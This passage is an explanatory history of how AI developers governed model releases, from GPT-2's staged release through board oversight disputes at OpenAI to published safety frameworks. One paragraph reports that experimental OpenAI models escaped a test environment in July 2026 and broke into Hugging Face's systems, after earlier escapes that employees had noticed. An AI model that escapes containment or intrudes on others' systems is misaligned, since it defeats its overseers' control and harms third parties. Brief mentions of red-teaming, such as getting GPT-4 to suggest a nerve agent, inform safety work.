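*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post, presented this as a way to escape the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several actors decides for everyone. A commenter replied that the gesture was purely symbolic because Leahy's copy didn't work well. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported that his model had a perplexity (roughly, the number of words it was choosing between) of 109 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 8.6 for OpenAI's. He doubted it was as dangerous as the version the public already had. But he also thought its weakness was easy to fix and that it could have given others a head start, so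 withholding it was not purely symbolic. Still, nobody learned whether the same conversation would have stopped someone with a model as good as OpenAI's. In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that trained large language models and published their weights.

On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a copy that performed slightly worse than the original. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users steer the style and content of the text, for example to resemble posts from a conspiracy forum.

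OpenAI had given very few people access to GPT-2, which was part of the trouble. Zellers's colleagues asked to study the model but were offered a limited demonstration of a smaller version, and the Brown students wanted to study it too but couldn't get it. Both groups built their own, partly because a policy meant to limit the number of copies had kept them from studying the original.

Google also helped, since Leahy, the Brown students, Zellers and Salesforce all trained their models on its cloud service. Leahy put the value of his free computing at about $43,000, while the Brown students used about $500,000 worth, most of it on experiments that proved unnecessary. Gokaslan thought a patient person could copy the model for under $10,000. He told Shevlane that Google wanted papers showing off its chips, and that its staff had asked the students to publish quietly. Yet in January 2020 other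 Google researchers held back a similar model of their own, a chatbot, because of safety and bias concerns.

### What the staged release achieved

Shevlane called the staged release a "partial success". He estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. Large companies were more likely than universities to cooperate, partly because they can tell employees not to publish and have lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal.

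It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. The lack of known misuse could mean that the precautions worked, that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, or that people misused it unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The episode also didn't test whether OpenAI would have stopped the release. In August it wrote that misuse, or a partner's findings, could change its plan to publish the full model. By November the Brown and Salesforce models were public, so withholding GPT-2 would have given little protection. OpenAI said it was completing the plan so that others would have a full test case, though a staff member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

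Seven years later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview over abilities that were much easier to measure than the persuasiveness of fake news. GPT-2's example may have influenced that decision, but a company alarmed by a model that can break into computers might have withheld it anyway.

### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, took up the question soon after the announcement. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI for researchers and managers from several laboratories. The guests could not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. One senior manager who had just designed a review process, though, left wanting to look into adding such a check.

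The staff then drew up questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might, a year later, regret publishing. Salesforce, an early user, consulted the Partnership before publishing CTRL and described this as a way to bring in values from across society. Shevlane found that the company had spoken only to the Partnership's staff, whom it had sign confidentiality agreements, and not to its member organisations. The staff made no recommendation on release. Salesforce answered the questions privately, sent back a summary of its conclusions and would not show Shevlane the answers. He concluded that the consultation was really structured self-reflection.

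In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations. It asked researchers to describe the possible consequences of their work in every paper, and laboratory managers to review those consequences early and praise staff who found problems. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers. The advice was useful in an academic field, where a reviewer can reject a paper. But a company could release a model without submitting a paper to anyone, and the most important new models were becoming commercial products.

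### Structured access

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and took over 100 times as much computation to train. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering it only through a programming interface, which let the company scan inputs and outputs and vet anyone who wanted to build a product with it. Shevlane named this kind of arrangement "structured access".

One OpenAI employee saw releasing GPT-3 through an interface as settling "some unfinished business from GPT-2". In 2019, giving GPT-2 to more researchers had meant trusting more people not to leak it. With an interface, many outsiders could study GPT-3 without holding a copy. OpenAI could also block individual harmful uses instead of withholding the whole model, and change its rules as it learned.

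OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, in stages in 2021, partly because it was worried about surveillance. People soon found that CLIP could steer other models to produce pictures from a description, a use that had not been prominent in OpenAI's planning. When a model can be downloaded, its developer can apply what it learns from unexpected uses only to the next release.

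Structured access spread more widely than the staged publication of weights, probably because it made money. OpenAI drew criticism for holding back GPT-2, but it could charge for GPT-3 by keeping the model on its servers. The arrangement also depended on the model being expensive to replicate. A student with donated computing could attempt to replicate GPT-2, but GPT-3 took much longer. OpenAI alone decided who could use GPT-3, for what, and how closely researchers could examine it.

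### A proposal for a review board

By spring 2022 developers had settled on very different release policies. Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience, a research project led by Hugging Face, favoured broad release. OpenAI sold access through its interface, and Microsoft gave selected academics similar access. Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) objected to each developer making this decision alone, because one bad release could harm everyone. They proposed a review board for foundation models, large models that people adapt to many uses.

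*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who got early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Liang and colleagues later worked out a fuller procedure.

A developer would announce which models were available and which questions it most wanted answered. A researcher would send a two- or three-page proposal covering the study's purpose, the access it needed and the possible harms. At least three board members, including one from the developer, would review it and might negotiate, for instance by offering access through an interface instead of the weights. The board would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request. The developer would make the final decision, but everyone could see if it had overruled the board.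 Liang and colleagues hoped that general norms would emerge from many such decisions, much as case law does.

They wanted the board's members to come from universities, companies and civil society. They thought the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, and that a board without any developers might achieve nothing. They also wanted access to widen in steps, each depending on safety tests and enough time for analysis.

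The board would have given outsiders a regular voice and a good deal of information, but no veto. It would have dealt only with researchers' access, so companies could still have launched public products, such as chatbots, without consulting it.

Nobody created such a board, although Jeff Dean of Google and Miles Brundage of OpenAI were among those who had commented on drafts of the proposal. Liang and colleagues had warned that it would need strong incentives for everyone involved, and the incentives look weak. Researchers didn't need a board's help to get models that EleutherAI had already published. OpenAI and Microsoft ran their own access programmes, and a board would have given them some free advice but opened each refusal to public scrutiny. Google and DeepMind would first have had to give outsiders access to their models. The proposal also didn't name a source of funding or a developer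 that had agreed to try it.

### Three companies' rules and one company's release

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint recommendations on deploying them. They advised providers to set and enforce rules against misuse, reduce harmful behaviour and document a model's known weaknesses. They also advised consulting people from varied backgrounds, sharing lessons learned and treating data labellers with respect. The agreement between competitors was notable but easy to reach, since the advice suited businesses that already kept their models on their own servers. The recommendations covered how to run a model after release and set no test for withholding one.

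Some of the advice was also hard to follow. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast, recorded that month, Percy Liang called the usual way of making models safer "a little bit reactive". After developers trained a model to stop doing one bad thing, it would do another.

Stability AI, which had not signed the recommendations, released its image generator Stable Diffusion that August. OpenAI was still admitting people to its own image generator, DALL-E 2, from a waiting list and filtering their requests. Stability AI had at first only hosted its model, but Solaiman noted that a leak cut this stage short before the company officially published the weights on 22 August. The licence prohibited many harmful uses, and the accompanying software had a filter for explicit images, which users could switch off.

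GPT-2's staged release had lasted about six months before the Brown students undercut it. With Stable Diffusion, a single company's decision permanently gave anyone with a suitable computer an image generator. In late September OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2, crediting improvements to its safety systems, though competition may have mattered too.

Open release remained common after that. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) named six developers that often released models openly, including Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by July 2024 a growing number of large laboratories were publishing some models and keeping others closed, depending on each model's capabilities. OpenAI joined them in August 2025 by publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which is about 80 times the size of the GPT-2 model it had held back in 2019.

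## Boards and joint committees inside companies, 2022 to 2025

When Liang and colleagues proposed their outside review board in 2022, some bodies inside AI companies already had formal power over releases. OpenAI had a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, and it ran a safety board jointly with Microsoft. In 2024 OpenAI added a committee that could halt a release. Anthropic created a trust to choose some of its directors.

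Much of what outsiders know about the OpenAI bodies comes from a trial in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. The jury rejected the suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers used several of them to make a case against OpenAI, and the company disputed parts of it.

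### What the board knew about ChatGPT

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company that built and sold its models. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

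OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board first. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," said Helen Toner, a director at the time, in a podcast interview covered by Fortune (2024). She repeated this under oath two years later and said she was used to the board not hearing about things, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director and Elon Musk's companion, gave the same account of the launch, California Insider (2026) reported.

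Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board a year after ChatGPT launched, responded to Toner in 2024. They wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project and that the model behind it, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months, according to Business Insider.

This is a reasonable defence if only the model's capabilities matter. But ChatGPT was free and required no programming, so it brought GPT-3.5 to far more people, and its success set off a rush among competitors. Zilis recalled many discussions at OpenAI about how to avoid an arms race, so the directors might have wanted to discuss timing. They did not know ChatGPT was coming, so they had no chance to delay it, and it is impossible to know whether they would have objected.

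### The joint safety board with Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and could put OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the search engine Bing. A review by OpenAI alone would not have covered those releases, so the two companies created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve new models before either company released them. Microsoft has said that the board's procedures date from 2021 and that the companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. Little is publicly known about who sat on the board, and both companies stood to profit from the models it reviewed.

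Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI hired 50 academics and other experts, who spent six months trying to make the model misbehave, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Findings like that gave reviewers concrete evidence to consider. But there is no public evidence that the joint board asked for this testing or held the model back for longer than OpenAI had planned.

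Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, without users knowing and before the joint board had assessed the model. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described the test to the jury, as reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft told the New York Times in June 2024 that its tests in India had not used GPT-4, but soon afterwards acknowledged that they had.

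If The New Yorker is right, OpenAI was the more careful partner. Its directors, however, complained that nobody had told them about the test. Altman reportedly did not mention it at a board meeting, although OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, according to Windows Central. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI's staff may have objected to the test while Altman kept quiet about it.

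The Indian test is a real case of the holdout problem Bostrom and colleagues described, because the joint board could stop a release only if both companies waited for its approval.

Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, reported a similar problem in 2025. Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved. Toner has also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

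At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version from November 2023, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the release, supported part of this claim. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the Deployment Safety Board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

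But Murati apparently also testified that the model did get its review. A summary on the website TokenFeed says she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and made sure the model went through the board anyway. If this was GPT-4 Turbo, Molo was wrong to say it skipped review, even if he was right about what Altman said.

David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's side paid to testify, was asked to assume that Molo's version was true. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is sensible because a company that skips a review without causing harm learns little about whether its next model is safe.

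The Deployment Safety Board is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. In Murati's account, an executive insisted on a review. The board might well have approved the model as quickly as it usually did.

### Why the directors could not make Altman's dismissal stick

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The four were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist.

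McCauley testified that the board had several "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his own concerns for about a year.

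Altman testified that he was completely shocked and that the directors would not explain what they meant by a lack of candour, according to Lopatto's (2026) live courtroom notes. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman paused and said, "I think so," The Mendocino Voice reported. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, thought the documents Murati produced mostly confused her own story.

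People still disagree about how much safety had to do with the dismissal. The Indian test was one of the warning signs that led to it. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. These accounts can be reconciled, because the directors thought that they could not oversee releases, or anything else, if they could not rely on what the chief executive told them. They did not say that any particular model was too dangerous to release.

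Altman was back within five days. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. According to California Insider, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and anyone who followed them. He was trying to prevent OpenAI's collapse and the loss of Microsoft's investment. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

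Even some staff who worked on safety wanted Altman back. Campbell signed the letter because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him and her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She may have been right. Although the directors could dismiss an executive, they had no way to make the staff stay. Staff who moved to Microsoft would have kept building frontier models, with no nonprofit board above them.

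Microsoft had this influence without needing votes on the board because it could offer jobs and computing power to everyone at OpenAI. In November 2023, that mattered more than its formal rights. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), a Microsoft executive testified that the company had a right to approve some of OpenAI's transactions but did not have a majority on the board.

OpenAI announced a new initial board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley left. Campbell worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

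OpenAI's old board is not known to have stopped or delayed any release. Its main power was to dismiss the chief executive, which is a clumsy way to deal with one risky model. Under a plan OpenAI published in December 2023, the board could instead reverse executives' decisions, and a new Safety Advisory Group would send its reports to executives and the board at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. The directors would no longer depend on Altman to tell them about a problem, at least if it reached the advisory group.

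### GPT-4o and the departures of 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster model that could also speak and interpret images, on 13 May 2024. The company had tested it in less than a week and had sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team began testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. An OpenAI spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners. A representative told reporters that top executives fully supported the team that ran the tests, according to the Sun Journal.

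The contrast with GPT-4's six months is striking but a little unfair, because outside experts had used those months to explore a new kind of model, whereas the week in May was for tests by OpenAI's own staff. GPT-4o was also not a huge advance on GPT-4. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have hurried because it recklessly put commercial success first, or because its managers thought people were exaggerating the dangers of current models.

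In either case, the order of events is hard to defend, because a company that has already invited people to a launch party will find it embarrassing to act on a bad result. OpenAI's board had the right to reverse the decision, but it is not known to have considered doing so, and the model came out on schedule.

The day after the launch, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving. Jan Leike resigned the same week. The two had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control, and OpenAI soon split the team's members among other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Later in 2024, OpenAI also dissolved Campbell's team, which studied whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. About half of the team's members, including Campbell, left the company rather than take another job there.

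OpenAI responds that it reorganised its safety work rather than abandoning it. At the trial, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the nonprofit board, said that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that other teams had taken over some of the dissolved teams' research. This fairly answers the claim that OpenAI stopped caring about safety altogether, but it doesn't address whether those 200 people could get a release postponed. Campbell also told the court that Musk's own AI company probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

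### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. Six signed anonymously. The group argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, because governments had little oversight of the companies and employees knew things that nobody else did. The group also doubted that unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's, were enough to overcome the financial incentives to avoid oversight.

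Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped that threat in May 2024, after journalists reported it.

The letter asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company might reasonably fear that a mistaken employee would leak its secrets. The signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, but an employee may find it hard to explain why a model is dangerous without revealing any.

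OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The letter included no request for power over releases, and no known delay resulted from it. Since the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's directors had heard about problems only if someone chose to tell them, and the letter addressed that weakness. How much employees may tell outsiders was still in dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

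### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a board Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about two weeks after releasing GPT-4o. Altman was one of its first members, so he would have helped review his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made Kolter chair and gave the committee the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's job as overseeing major model releases. OpenAI had such a committee two years before AI companies promised board reviews under the White House accord of September 2026.

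Kolter's panel had four members in late 2025 and could halt a release it found unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). He said it considered everything from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that might damage people's mental health.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, because they supervise charities. They used this leverage to obtain commitments about safety as well as about the nonprofit's property. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

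- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The company had to put this right in a contract and give the attorney general a copy.
- It can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- On safety and security, the directors of the new company may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
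- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings, and must receive the information that its directors get.
- OpenAI must warn the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority.

Delaware's attorney general also secured the nonprofit's exclusive power to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to Mondaq. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that it was unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to oversee a company like this, and that the safety committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

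These terms fix several weaknesses that had undone the earlier boards. The committee can stop one model without dismissing anyone. Its chair doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's account, and a state official can sue OpenAI if it breaks the agreement. The terms do less about the problem of November 2023, since OpenAI's staff and investors could still revolt if the committee blocked an important product for months.

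The committee is also the only OpenAI body for which there is sworn evidence of delayed releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

Management agreed to both of the committee's requests for a delay, which is real influence, but Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. In July 2025, Altman postponed the open-weight model that became gpt-oss-120b, citing a need for more safety tests. The committee may have requested that delay, or it may have been management's own idea. OpenAI released well over a dozen models between September 2024 and the trial, so formal delays were rare. Most of the models may have been safe enough, or the committee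 may rarely have looked hard enough to object. Nobody has yet seen what happens when management refuses a request.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job properly. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Until September 2026, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI then added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. That left two of 11 directors without a seat on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a report by consumer and governance critics.

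Power over releases is also of limited use when a model causes harm before its release. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The committee's formal remit covers model development as well as deployment, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes that employees had noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants and alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable.

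### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. In 2023 the company announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Paul Christiano was one of the first five. The trustees can choose a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. They chose their first, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joined him on the board in 2025.

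Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy decide whether a model that may need stronger safeguards can go ahead. Before proceeding, they must share their decision and the evidence for it with the directors and the trustees. The trustees do not approve or veto individual models, but they can appoint directors who might replace the chief executive. That is an even less direct way to stop a release than the one OpenAI's directors tried in 2023.

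The Trust has an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement because Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, while nearly all of OpenAI's nonprofit directors also have a duty to the company they are supposed to oversee. But this leaves the trustees further from the company's decisions.

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic describes this as a failsafe for an experimental structure, and it would be useful if the trustees turned out to be incompetent. Critics worry that it makes the Trust powerless when its judgment would cost investors a lot of money. OpenAI's investors had no such right in 2023 and still got their way, so the clause may matter less than how many employees would side with the trustees.

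By the end of 2025 there was no widely known case of the Trust stopping or delaying a release. Anthropic's best-known delay up to then was its managers' decision, made before the Trust existed. The company had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, partly to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for more than three months and the gap between Claude and other available models had narrowed.

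## Published safety thresholds and how well they were kept, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but the public doesn't know in advance what would make it do so. Safety frameworks are an attempt to fix that. In them, a developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and promises certain safeguards, or a halt, if a model has them. Anyone can then compare the company's conduct with its promise. Since 2023 most leading developers have published a framework, and several have since weakened theirs.

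### From a test to a signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up the development of AI itself. OpenAI wants to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High, and even during development if a model reaches Critical.

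A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology if it could give people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can't test this directly, so it tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory experiment failed, an obstacle that usually stops novices. One test has 322 virology questions, each followed by several statements, and the model must pick all the true ones and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists got 22% right on average. OpenAI set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score that one expert in five beat.

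GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 56%, according to the safety report OpenAI published with it, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It exceeded the warning level on three of four such tests. For this comparison, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

OpenAI staff send test scores to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which makes an overall judgment rather than relying on the scores alone and can ask for more research. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, but acknowledged that later laboratory studies might change its assessment.

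When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and, before release, against misuse. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for users who get around the refusals, or give access only to people it trusts. The advisory group reads a second report on how well these safeguards work, then recommends release, more tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's executives make the final decision and can reject the advice, while the board's safety committee oversees them.

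OpenAI can invite outsiders to test a model or its safeguards, and it publishes a summary, but the outsiders have no vote. OpenAI chooses the tests, the warning levels and the amount of remaining risk it will accept.

### How the frameworks spread

In July 2023, before any developer had a safety framework, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous abilities, and protecting unreleased weights from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The first seven companies' commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The commitments didn't specify a test result that would require a company to hold back a model.

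Anthropic went further that September with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. The company worked out levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

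OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a promise to release a model only if it rated the risk "medium" or lower after applying safeguards, and to develop a model further only if that rating was "high" or lower.

Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The signatories included the leading American companies, as well as xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai). But each company would set its own thresholds, so all 16 could keep these commitments while accepting very different levels of risk.

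### The race to the top

Anthropic had hoped that rivals would copy its policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top" and explained it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One company shows that a precaution is practical, and competition for staff, customers and good press pushes others to adopt it. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

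Company documents record some of the copying. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic (2026) reported that some companies had adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. GovAI, an AI governance research group, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California, New York and the European Union later built laws on such frameworks.

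Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because it works best for the leading company, but that company also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate" for AI that powerful. He also pointed out that a company can get others to follow without being first, which Amodei concedes.

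Mowshowitz likes the recruiting trick but sees a small flaw. Candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

In these examples, companies mostly copied precautions that burden them less than holding back a model would. A filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers, but a company that pauses for a long time could lose its lead. The spread of filters and reports is therefore good evidence for Amodei's mechanism, but weak evidence that it could make a competitor delay a release.

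### Two releases in 2025

Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model did. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and tightened security around the model's weights. There is no public sign that the policy delayed the release, but it did change what customers got. Anthropic says the policy also led it to develop better classifiers.

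Anthropic also changed the policy eight days before it released Opus 4. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing the weights. Anthropic could then meet this easier standard.

In the second case, Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b. Under its framework, OpenAI has to reassess a model before publishing the weights, and its tests should include the kind of retraining an attacker might do. OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold, and then published the model. It is unclear whether the framework prompted the delay.

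### Less time for tests, and late reports

Other releases in 2025 gave safety advocates less reason for confidence. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

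Days later, OpenAI published the revised framework, which gave automated tests a larger role because the company was releasing models more often. Experts would do slower, deeper studies when the advisory group wanted more evidence. This is a reasonable way to handle many small updates, but automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI had not promised a minimum testing period, so it could cut testing from months to days without breaking its framework.

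Reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card and published one the following month. Companies had promised the White House that they would report publicly on safety. When a report appears after a release, people outside the company can't use it to object beforehand.

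### How companies loosened their commitments

Under a new clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company can lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

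The clause makes some sense, because one company's restraint achieves little once a rival offers the same ability. But it ties OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful frontier developer. If every company had such a clause, one reckless release could let all the others lower their standards to just above that developer's.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version more clearly reasoned than the old one and welcomed its attention to the internal use of misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. But the critique concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

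Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. It gave three reasons.

The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. This is a real problem, although it could equally be a reason to release models more slowly.

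The second reason was politics. Anthropic had expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly and cared more about growth and competitiveness.

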